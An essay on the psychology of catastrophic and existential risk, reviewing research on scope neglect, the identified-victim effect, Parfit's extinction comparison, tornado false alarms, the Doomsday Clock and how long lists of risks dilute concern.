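The answers may have more ordinary explanations. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, ranging from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so someone who went by the percentages had little reason to offer much more for the largest number. People may also treat such a question as a request to support a good cause, and offer the amount they usually give. That would still be insensitivity to scope, but it wouldn't show that their feelings had failed to respond to the larger number.

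### One child or many

Charities have long put one named child on their posters instead of a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether this raises more money. People who had just finished another experiment could donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the scale of the problem to Rokia's story seemed to make people give less.

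Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) asked Israelis to contribute to a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels, which would save either one sick child or a group of eight. People gave far more for the single child. But when Kogut and Ritov let people choose between helping one child and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. In a later study, Swedish students gave less to Rokia and a boy called Moussa together than other students gave to either child alone, and felt less positive about giving. Slovic based his collapsing curve on such results.

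These findings have not held up well. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists, under *Sympathy and callousness*, one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, published by Maximilian Maier and colleagues in 2024. Maier's group found no advantage for an identified victim, and their estimate of the effect was zero to three decimal places. In 2016, Lee and Feeley had pooled 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, so identification explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in giving. When Maier's group corrected the same data for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

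Researchers also repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 1,835 Americans. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and could give some of it to save either one child or eight. They offered about $3 on average, and neither the number of children nor a name and photograph made a reliable difference. The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, because many people offered all of it. But the original finding came from just over a hundred students, and the new sample was large enough to detect a much smaller effect.

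People gave about as much for eight children as for one. This counts against compassion fade, in which people give less as the number of victims grows, but it looks a lot like scope neglect, since eight times as many lives were at stake.

There is therefore much better evidence that feeling stays roughly flat as victims multiply than that it falls. When people consider one case at a time, they respond weakly to differences in number, and they value a rescue less if it solves only a small share of a large problem. Both tendencies weaken when people can compare the options side by side. A 2019 meta-analysis by Marcus Butts and colleagues did report that larger groups receive less help, but publication bias in the underlying studies can distort pooled results. Lifton based his account of psychic numbing on interviews, and nobody could ethically test it by experiment.

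### Is it the size or the coverage?

"Genocide in Darfur is real," Slovic wrote during the mass killings in that region of western Sudan, "but we do not 'feel' that reality." If he was right, a catastrophe can feel unreal even while it is happening and reporters are describing it, so a lack of precedent can't be the only cause of that feeling.

But few people saw much of Darfur. Slovic himself reports that in all of 2004, ABC's nightly news gave the genocide 18 minutes, NBC's gave it five and CBS's gave it three. The Indian Ocean tsunami that December killed more than 200,000 people, and private donors gave over $1 billion. If compassion collapses when the numbers are large, people should not have given so much. Slovic attributes the donations to vivid coverage, which suggests that what people saw mattered more than how many had died.

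Christopher Olivola has a different explanation for why people barely distinguish between large death tolls. Writing for the British Academy, he argues that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, so people know of many tolls between two and ten but hardly any between 200,000 and 300,000. The second difference would therefore feel smaller. His model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country that seldom has large ones. In 2009, Olivola and Namika Sagara reported that changing which death tolls people saw beforehand altered their choices about risks to life.

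If this is right, people struggle to feel the scale of extinction partly because they have too little to compare it with. A catastrophe that killed one billion people and one that killed eight billion would both be worse than anything on record, so people who judge by rank would put both at the top of the scale and have no way to tell them apart.

### Parfit's two differences

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked a question about just this range in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

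1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, because that war already causes nearly all the deaths. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, but killing the last 1% would end all the history that could follow. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for perhaps another billion years.

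Schubert (2018), in the talk *Psychology of existential risk*, noted that Parfit had made a psychological prediction as well as a moral claim. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested the prediction on 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British students. They replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% and did not specify the catastrophe's cause. Participants first ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and extinction. Participants who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

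Parfit had predicted correctly. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but in the plain version of the question only about 23% of the British public found it uniquely bad. The share rose to about half in each of three variations. In one, the victims were zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but sterilized 80% or 100% of people. In the third, the catastrophe killed people as before, but the researchers briefly reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. When the researchers instead told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future far better than the present, about three-quarters found extinction uniquely bad.

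### Numbed, or of another opinion?

Someone who feels every death equally would give the same answer as the majority. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people takes 6.4 billion lives, and going from there to extinction takes another 1.6 billion, so for that person the first step is four times as bad as the second. For someone whose feelings follow the concave curve, it is more than thirteen times as bad. Because both would give the majority's answer, the 23% figure is not evidence that people could no longer feel the difference between 6.4 billion deaths and eight billion, and we cannot tell from the majority's answer which participants were numb.

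People can find extinction uniquely bad only if they value something besides the lives of those who die, such as future generations or the survival of the species. Slovic allowed for this in another of his curves, which bends upward because very large losses threaten a whole group's existence.

The variations suggest that many people do hold such values but don't always think of them. Schubert and colleagues concluded that participants were focusing on the immediate death and suffering. People don't usually think of zebras as individuals, so the loss of the species comes to mind more easily. When people are sterilised instead of killed, there are no immediate deaths to focus on, so the lost future is easier to notice. Numbing would not obviously explain why answers changed when the victims were zebras.

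Attention doesn't explain everyone's answer. After the reminder, about half of the participants still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some may have skimmed the reminder. Others may think, as a number of philosophers do, that people who never exist lose nothing by it, so extinction is dreadful only because it kills everyone alive. Still others may expect the future to be much like the present and not think that losing it would be as bad as billions of deaths. That would fit the much stronger response when the future was described as wonderful, although participants could also easily infer from that description which answer the researchers expected.

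Schubert and colleagues asked the plain question of a small group already committed to reducing existential risk, and most of them did find extinction uniquely bad. They had presumably already thought about the long future, but like Carlsmith, they may have been convinced without feeling it. The study measured only judgements, so we can infer little from it about how much dread either group felt.

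Speakers have a reason to be careful about describing extinction as eight billion deaths. Measured in deaths, extinction is only 25% worse than a catastrophe that kills four people in five. A speaker who wants listeners to see a larger difference has to talk about what the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could go on to do.

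## What repeated warnings do to belief and attention

If repeated warnings cause complacency, people who hear a warning for the fiftieth time feel less than they did at first, or do less about it. Psychologists know of several processes that could have this effect, but also of some that would make a repeated warning stronger.

### Three reasons to ignore a siren

Imagine three neighbours in a town where the tornado siren sounds several times a year. Anna believes the siren means danger, but her heart no longer races when she hears it. Ben thinks the forecasters are usually wrong. Carla trusts the forecasters and finds their warnings as frightening as ever, so she has turned off the alerts on her phone.

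Anna has habituated to the siren, Ben's distrust is the cry-wolf effect, and Carla's avoidance is warning fatigue. None of them goes down to the cellar, so an observer couldn't tell these reactions apart. But Anna might respond if the siren had a new sound, Ben if a forecast came true, and Carla after a year with fewer alerts.

Habituation is the easiest of these effects to demonstrate. In 2018 Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to study people who saw computer-security warnings every day for a working week. Their attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, but it fell less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. People may not tune out an article about extinction in the same way, because a pop-up interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

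Surveys provide some evidence of fatigue. In the Reuters Institute's 2022 survey of news audiences, 38% said they often or sometimes avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Of those who avoided it, 43% complained of too much coverage of subjects such as politics and Covid-19. These people were avoiding news in general, so the survey can't show how many would read about a catastrophic risk if they heard about it less often.

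### Repetition can make a claim more convincing

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions held two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students' ratings of these rose whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in, and treat that ease as a sign that it is true.

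Someone who has read fifty times that AI could cause human extinction may find it more plausible than someone who has read it once, even if none of the articles gave a new argument. But repetition should make reassuring claims more believable by just as much. In two small experiments that Mary Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, people who accepted climate science found climate-sceptical claims more believable if they had seen them once before. Repetition also made claims that agreed with the science more believable.

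Familiarity may also make a hazard seem safer. In a 2009 study by Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz, people judged invented food additives to be more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce. If things that are easy to process seem safer as well as truer, a campaigner who keeps repeating "AI could kill everyone" might make the claim more believable and AI less alarming.

News coverage can also strengthen a warning by keeping the subject on people's minds. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave this effect its name, agenda-setting, after studying undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters called most important closely matched those the local news covered most. The match doesn't show which caused which, but in later experiments, people who watched more stories about a problem came to rank it as more important. On this account,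 people would care less about a threat when the warnings stopped.

### Truer but less shocking

Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, found an effect closer to what the complacency claim predicts. In seven experiments with 3,301 people, published in 2022, participants judged acts of wrongdoing less unethical if they had already read about them. They also felt less negative about those acts, and the difference in judgement disappeared when Effron told participants to judge by reason instead of emotion.

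Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron then tested this outside the laboratory. They sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about companies behaving badly, such as a cosmetics firm that harmed animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoing in the repeated headlines as less unethical than wrongdoing that was new to them. Repetition also made invented wrongdoing seem more likely to have happened.

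Repeated warnings of extinction might work in the same way, making people more likely to believe them but less moved by them. That would link the two claims about catastrophic risk, because repetition would be one reason the risks feel unreal. But Pillai and colleagues asked people for moral judgements about companies. Readers have no reason to fear a cosmetics firm, and fear for their own lives may not fade as indignation does.

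*Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2020), an experiment on nuclear preparedness, came closer to testing a repeated warning. Americans who saw one of four messages about what to do after a nuclear explosion remembered the advice better and felt more confident about it than people who saw none. The researchers also contacted some participants a second time. In this group, people who accepted the message more readily were more likely to say they would get indoors, and the link was stronger than among new participants. If repetition had caused fatigue, the link should have been weaker. But two contacts are very few, and people who were tired of the subject may not have returned. The messages also gave practical advice on how to survive, which most warnings about extinction do not.

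### The shock that never came

To study false alarms, the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they generally showed less fear, as measured by physical signs such as heart rate (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). A lower heart rate alone can't show whether a volunteer has stopped believing the experimenter or has just got used to the threat.

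About three-quarters of tornado warnings issued in the United States are false alarms, so these warnings are useful for studying the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found strong but indirect evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. They compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for tornado strength and how much notice people had, they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries when the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe who took shelter, so they had to infer from the casualties that people were ignoring the warnings.

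In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, yet they didn't think they had experienced more false alarms than people elsewhere. Ben's kind of distrust can't easily explain this, because he has to notice that the forecasters are often wrong before he stops trusting them. Habituation like Anna's might explain it, because it doesn't require an opinion about the forecasters. The counties may also differ in some way unrelated to warnings.

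Residents had little chance to judge accurately how often tornado warnings were false, because the National Weather Service did not tell the public when one was. Trainor and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. Some called a warning a false alarm if the tornado changed direction, and others if it missed their property.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of just over 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people protected themselves. The result on the number of warnings counts against the idea that people respond less the more often they hear a warning. But nearly everyone surveyed lived with frequent false alarms. The average ratio was about 88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every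 warning over five years had been false. With so little variation, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

People in these surveys who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also act more often. But in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to the next warning. They also found that missed tornadoes damaged trust.

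Forecasters can't protect their reputation simply by warning less. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters began requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell, but forecasters also missed more storms and gave residents less time to take cover.

As Demuth, Lazrus and Morss note, most of this evidence comes from experiments and from surveys taken at one time. Researchers have mostly compared different people, but the complacency claim is about how the same person changes. Still, if false alarms always made people strongly complacent, the effect should be easy to find in places where most warnings are false. The evidence suggests a weaker and less consistent effect. People may also forgive a false alarm about a tornado more readily than one about the end of the world, because the first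 takes only an hour in the cellar, while the second might have led them to change careers or decide against having children.

### When distrust is reasonable

Ben may be reasoning well. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a source of warnings is equally likely to be informative or uninformative. Nothing happens after 70% of warnings from an informative source. For an uninformative source the figure is 98%, because disasters are rare and the source can't tell when one is coming. The listener then hears five warnings, and nothing happens after any of them.

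- If the source is informative, the chance of five quiet outcomes is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168.
- If it is uninformative, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904.
- The probability that it is informative is therefore 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.904), or about 16%.

She is right to trust the source less, but she may still have good reason to act on its sixth warning. At the start, she should have put the chance of a disaster following any given warning at 16%. That chance is now about 6%, which is easily enough to justify an hour in the cellar.

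She could also regain her trust quickly. A disaster is 15 times as likely to follow a warning from an informative source as one from an uninformative source (30% against 2%), so one correct warning would cancel out about eight false alarms.

People cannot regain trust in this way after a warning of extinction, because nobody would survive to see it proved right. Imagine 1,000 towns, each with an informative source that issues five storm warnings. In about 832 of them, at least one storm will arrive, and people will end up trusting the source more than they did at first. In the other 168, people will see five false alarms and lose trust in an informative source. Now imagine 1,000 planets, each with an equally good source that issues five warnings of extinction. About 832 of them will have no survivors. Everyone still alive will be on the other 168, where five false alarms will mislead them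 about how good the source is.

A listener who can't tell which kind of source she has could still be right to put the chance that it's informative at 16%. If another 1,000 planets had uninformative sources, about 904 of them would survive, and planets with informative sources would make up 16% of all the survivors. This is Thomas's point about counting survival as evidence, and people who reject it would stay closer to even odds. Either way, a listener learns little from the fact that the source has never been right, because any living person could say the same about the best possible source of extinction warnings.

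The 70% figure is also far too low for most such warnings. Someone who says there is a 5% chance of extinction in the next decade gives a quiet decade a 95% chance. If quiet practically always follows warnings from an uninformative source, five quiet outcomes lower a reader's belief that the source is informative only from 50% to about 44%.

### The argument from failed predictions

Many people distrust warnings about AI because earlier warnings about other dangers proved wrong. The simplest version of this argument, that every prediction of civilisation's end has failed and so this one will too, is weak because every prediction that civilisation would have ended by now would be wrong even if it were about to end.

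In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor makes a better argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Since the First World War, large audiences have believed in turn that bombing, radioactive fallout, overpopulation and pollution would destroy civilisation.
2. These beliefs spread in much the same way. Experts described an extreme possibility, some of them then told a vivid story in which it happened soon, and journalists and novelists repeated the story without the experts' caveats.
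3. The public has a large appetite for such stories, whether or not the danger is real.
4. So when a prediction of doom becomes popular and respected experts support it, this is only weak evidence that it is true.
5. Listeners should therefore ask for the complete argument, including the steps from "possible" to "soon".

Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. According to Landau-Taylor, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but it did not occur on anything like the scale he described.

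In terms of the calculation above, Landau-Taylor is saying that public alarm is an uninformative source. He thinks the same public appetite brought both Ehrlich and today's AI researchers to prominence, so it doesn't matter that they are different people.

His list of failed predictions is less one-sided than it looks. He writes that industry solved the problem of pollution, but also that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law, so some of the warnings may have helped prevent what they described. He also counts only predictions of total collapse, none of which could have come true before he wrote. A list that included smaller disasters would have to include correct warnings, such as those from virologists who predicted a pandemic before 2020 and interwar writers who foresaw the bombing of cities.

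Even if the argument works, it only gives listeners a reason to ignore a warning's popularity. Landau-Taylor accepts that they still have to judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918. Someone who became worried about AI because everyone else seemed worried should therefore worry less, though someone who had worked through the arguments about AI would have less reason to change her mind.

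It is also hard to say when a warning about AI would count as a false alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the danger, deliberately avoids giving dates. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has a date in its title, but its forecasters later explained that 2027 was only the most likely single year and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Readers who remember only the title may decide in January 2028 that the forecast failed.

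Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened within 20 or 30 years. He offers no data for this, and concern about nuclear war doesn't fit the pattern well.

### Eighty years of warnings about nuclear war

Scientists have been warning the public about nuclear war since 1945. In June 1982, about a million people marched to New York's Central Park to demand nuclear disarmament. If people had simply grown used to the warnings, they should have been doing less about them by then.

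Fiske found that most Americans did nothing of the kind. *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl, 2020) reports that other psychologists of the 1980s also found that most people seldom thought or worried about nuclear war. These findings show that worry and action were rare, but not that either had been more common before the warnings began to accumulate.

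Lytle and Karl surveyed 2,050 Americans in the spring of 2018 and 1,479 that summer. On average, people put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetime at about 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is close to the estimates Fiske collected for the period up to the mid-1980s, although hers were for nuclear war rather than a nuclear attack. Many people who answer "50" on such a scale may also just mean that they don't know. There is no sign here that decades of false alarms had persuaded people that the risk was small, but they had put little effort into thinking about it. Fewer than a quarter clicked on any of the links to more information offered at the end of the survey.

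Older people gave lower estimates. Lytle and Karl's model predicts 50 for an 18-year-old and 33 for an 80-year-old. Older people may believe warnings less because they have lived through more of them, but they also have fewer years left in which an attack could happen. People who used more news media gave higher estimates, which fits agenda-setting better than fatigue. But people who said they followed current events closely gave slightly lower estimates, so the amount of news people see can't be the whole explanation.

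Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. In Italy, online searches for "nuclear war" peaked on the day of the invasion, fell by half within three weeks and had dropped by four-fifths by mid-April. Psychologists asked the same panel of nearly 400 Italians about the risk in March, May and July. Their worry about a nuclear world war fell sharply between March and May and then more slowly, and they thought such a war less and less likely.

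The Italians' concern fell as the warnings became rarer, which is what agenda-setting would predict. The researchers searched the websites of 22 Italian newspapers and found 921 headlines about the war in the first half of March, 355 in early May and 127 in early July. Words expressing fear were about twice as common in the March headlines as in the later ones. Official nuclear threats also became less frequent, so people had some reason to think the danger had passed. To attribute the decline to habituation, which it resembles, we would need to see concern fall while the warnings continued at the same rate.

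Panel members also rated how they felt when they thought about nuclear war, regardless of its likelihood. Their feelings became only slightly less negative between March and July. It seems they still found nuclear war dreadful but no longer expected the fighting in Ukraine to lead to it.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is probably the best-known repeated warning of catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, created it in 1947. The time left until midnight represents how close humanity is to destroying itself. A board of experts now sets the clock once a year, and since 2007 has considered climate change and new technologies as well as nuclear weapons.

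| Year | Time to midnight | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning most nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Breakdown of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of arms control, climate change |
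| 2026 | 85 seconds | Arms race, climate change, biological threats, AI |

The Doomsday Clock's present setting, which the Bulletin's board announced on 27 January 2026, is the closest to midnight so far. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin complained that the major powers had become more aggressive instead of heeding a similar warning it gave the year before. It said that far too many leaders had "grown complacent and indifferent".

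Some critics think the Clock encourages complacency. *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site PJ Media, compares it to a smoke alarm that never stops and concludes that people will ignore it. DT Next's *Mobilising fear*, first published in The Conversation, argues that constant talk of apocalypse may dull people's sense of risk or help politicians justify policies that depend on fear. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), a reporter who had followed the announcements for a decade admitted that he felt "numb and cynical" about them. He sounds habituated, but he also wondered whether nuclear weapons now seemed like an old-fashioned fear beside the power of the technology companies, in which case a newer worry may have displaced the old one.

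Other critics object that the Clock is inaccurate. A writer in UnHerd thinks that nuclear weapons are much less likely to be used than they once were, and that the Bulletin confuses fear with reality. The setting doesn't follow the number of weapons. In 1986, the Clock was at three minutes to midnight and there were roughly 70,000 warheads, compared with about 12,200 now, according to Common Dreams' *Remembering the Missed Opportunity of Reykjavík as Nuclear Doomsday Looms* (2026). But fewer warheads do not necessarily make war less likely, and the board now considers other dangers too.

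The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, describes the Clock as an assessment of present conditions and a warning that people can still act, not a prediction (The Korea Times, *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win*, 2026). So a year without a catastrophe is not, strictly speaking, a false alarm. But people who hear every January that midnight is seconds away may count it as one, much as residents of tornado country use their own definitions of a false alarm.

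People would learn more from the Clock if it moved in both directions, as it did during the Cold War. Anyone who trusted the board in 1984 had reason to feel relieved in 1991. But the board has not moved the Clock away from midnight since 2010. Someone who has heard every year for 16 years that things are worse, or no better, learns little from hearing it again, even if the board is right each time.

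The board also has little room left to move the Clock closer to midnight. It moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85 in 2026, and few people could say what those four seconds meant. Joseph Cirincione, who has worked on nuclear policy for decades, told 404 Media that so close to midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power". He still thinks the Bulletin would be foolish to give up the Clock, because it "has a proven track record" and no other symbol has attracted nearly as much attention. Bell says that traffic to the Bulletin's website is rising, and doubts that a plain statement from scientists would reach as many people.

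They have good evidence that the Clock gets attention, but not that it makes people act. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East may also be bringing more people to the website. The critics have no better evidence for their side. The reporter describes his own reaction, but neither he nor the other critics compare people who have seen the announcements with similar people who haven't.

An experiment would show the Doomsday Clock's effect on people better than polls taken before and after an announcement. The Bulletin's board moves the Clock forward when it thinks the world has become more dangerous, so a change in the polls could come from the events themselves. Researchers could give one group the Bulletin's statement with the Clock, another the same statement without it, and a third something unrelated, and then offer everyone a chance to donate or write to a politician. To find out whether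 repetition makes people complacent, they would have to repeat this with the same people every January for several years.

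## What happens when many risks are put in one list

The Bulletin's board sums up several dangers in one clock setting, but most people who write about more than one catastrophe list them. A long list might weaken a reader's concern even the first time she sees it. Psychologists have found some effects that suggest it would and others that suggest it would strengthen her concern, but almost none of their experiments used lists of catastrophes.

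### Three lists and their purposes

*Existential Risks* (2002), an early catalogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts the dangers into four groups. In a "bang", a sudden disaster kills everyone. In a "crunch", people survive but can never fulfil humanity's potential. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation develops but achieves only a small part of what it could have, while in a "whimper" it gradually loses everything we value. The eleven bangs include nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and asteroids, but also the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Bostrom ranked them roughly by probability, mainly to give other researchers something to discuss.

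Toby Ord, another philosopher, estimated how likely each danger was in *The Precipice* (2020). He wanted to show readers how much the risks differ in size, and warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
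| Unforeseen dangers that people create | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers that people create | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Supervolcanoes, natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Far more people in government and business see the third list, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). It covers 33 risks, few of them existential, and draws on a survey of over 1,300 people. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also titled *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the report is meant to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. When the Forum asked which risk was most pressing for 2026, 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade,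 finance and technology as weapons, and 14% chose armed conflict between states.

The Forum also ranks the risks by severity over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes" of AI come 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, as Dawn reported in *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026*. A reader who saw only one ranking would get the wrong idea of what the respondents thought about AI. Ranks also don't show how large a risk is. A risk can drop several places because others have risen, although the Forum found that the severity scores of most environmental risks had fallen too.

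### Combining and averaging

Suppose a list contains five independent risks of extinction this century, with chances of 10%, 3%, 1%, 1% and 0.1%. To find the chance that at least one of them happens, we multiply the chances of surviving each one and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.145, or about 14.5%.

The average of the five numbers is about 3%. The two figures move in opposite directions as the list grows.

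| Risks on the list | Chance that at least one happens | Average of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10%, 3% | 12.7% | 6.5% |
| 10%, 3%, 1% | 13.6% | 4.7% |
| 10%, 3%, 1%, 1% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| 10%, 3%, 1%, 1%, 0.1% | 14.5% | 3.0% |

Someone who averaged the risks instead of combining them would feel safer each time she read about a danger with a below-average chance of happening. The risks may not be independent, since a war could make an engineered pandemic more likely, for example. But however they are connected, the chance that at least one happens can't be lower than the largest single risk (10%) or higher than the sum of them all (15.1%), so an answer of 3% must be wrong.

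Ord's table shows the same effect on a real list. If we treat his eleven causes as independent, the four largest have a combined risk of 17.6%, and adding the other seven raises it only to 17.8%, slightly above Ord's own total of 1 in 6. But adding those seven lowers the average risk per cause from 4.7% to 1.7%.

Hardly anyone would average these numbers in a homework problem, but people do find it hard to combine small chances. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which a tenth were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the first bet, although it wins 50% of the time and the second wins 52%. Seven independent 10% risks of extinction would also give a 52% chance of at least one catastrophe,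 and people who prefer the first bet would probably guess too low. They may not be averaging, however. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the 10% and don't adjust it far enough.

### The drug that sounded safer

The closest experiments on lists of dangers use lists of drug side effects. American television advertisements for prescription drugs have to mention both serious side effects and common minor ones, so the same list may include suicidal thoughts and dry mouth. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested whether including the minor ones makes the whole list sound less serious.

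In one study, 804 Americans listened to a real advertisement for Cymbalta, a drug for depression. Half heard all 78 seconds of it. The others heard a version that was three seconds shorter because the researchers had cut nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe. The same happened with printed material about three other real drugs and with an invented sleeping pill.

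| Drug | Severity with major side effects only (out of 7) | Severity with minor ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Xylopinol (invented) | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The difference was small but consistent across the studies, at 0.285 standard deviations overall. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the shorter list would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

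People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement had not stopped listening, since they correctly recalled slightly more of the major side effects than people who heard the short version (3.18 against 2.78). People who remembered more of these effects thought the drug more dangerous, but only if they had heard the short version.

Sivanathan and Kakkar think people form an overall impression by averaging, so each mild item pulls it down. In the study with the invented pill, they showed a third group the full list with the major side effects in large red type. This group's rating was 5.84, almost the same as for the major effects alone. The red type may have led people to give the serious items more weight in the average. It may also simply have alarmed them, and the researchers did not test red type on a list of only the major effects.

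In four of the studies, people who saw the longer list also rated the overall risk of using the drug 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, even though additional side effects such as headaches don't make a drug less risky. The main result alone could have been sensible, because when people are asked "How serious are the side effects?" and the list includes a dry mouth, the typical side effect on that list really is milder. People may have taken the longer list as a sign that the company was hiding nothing, but then large red type should not have made much difference.

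The evidence that dilution changes what people want is weaker. In three of the studies, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. The researchers' claim that the longer list made drugs more appealing depends on an indirect effect: the list lowered severity ratings, and people who gave lower ratings liked the drug more.

### Other evidence of averaging

The idea is older than the drug experiments. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Norman Anderson argued that people combine information about a person or thing by taking a weighted average. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described the "dilution effect", in which useless facts make people's predictions less extreme. As Sivanathan and Kakkar explain, researchers have since found the effect in judgements of a suspect's guilt, students' ability and consumer brands. Their own studies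 found that relevant but weak information also produces it.

Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz found in 2012 that people who put a package together don't foresee that adding a weaker item can make the whole seem weaker. They asked some participants to choose a penalty for littering, either a $750 fine or the same fine plus two hours of community service. Most chose the combination, presumably because it is harsher. But people who judged just one of the penalties thought the fine alone was more severe. Someone writing a list of catastrophes may similarly add a supervolcano to strengthen the case and make readers less worried instead.

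### Does dilution apply to catastrophes?

A list of side effects describes one drug, so readers naturally form a single impression of it. They may never form an overall impression of nuclear war and asteroids, which are separate dangers with separate causes. A dry mouth is a minor side effect because it is less severe than, say, a stroke. The minor entries in Ord's table are only less likely than the others, since every entry would be an existential catastrophe. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding improbable catastrophes to a list lowers concern as adding mild side effects does.

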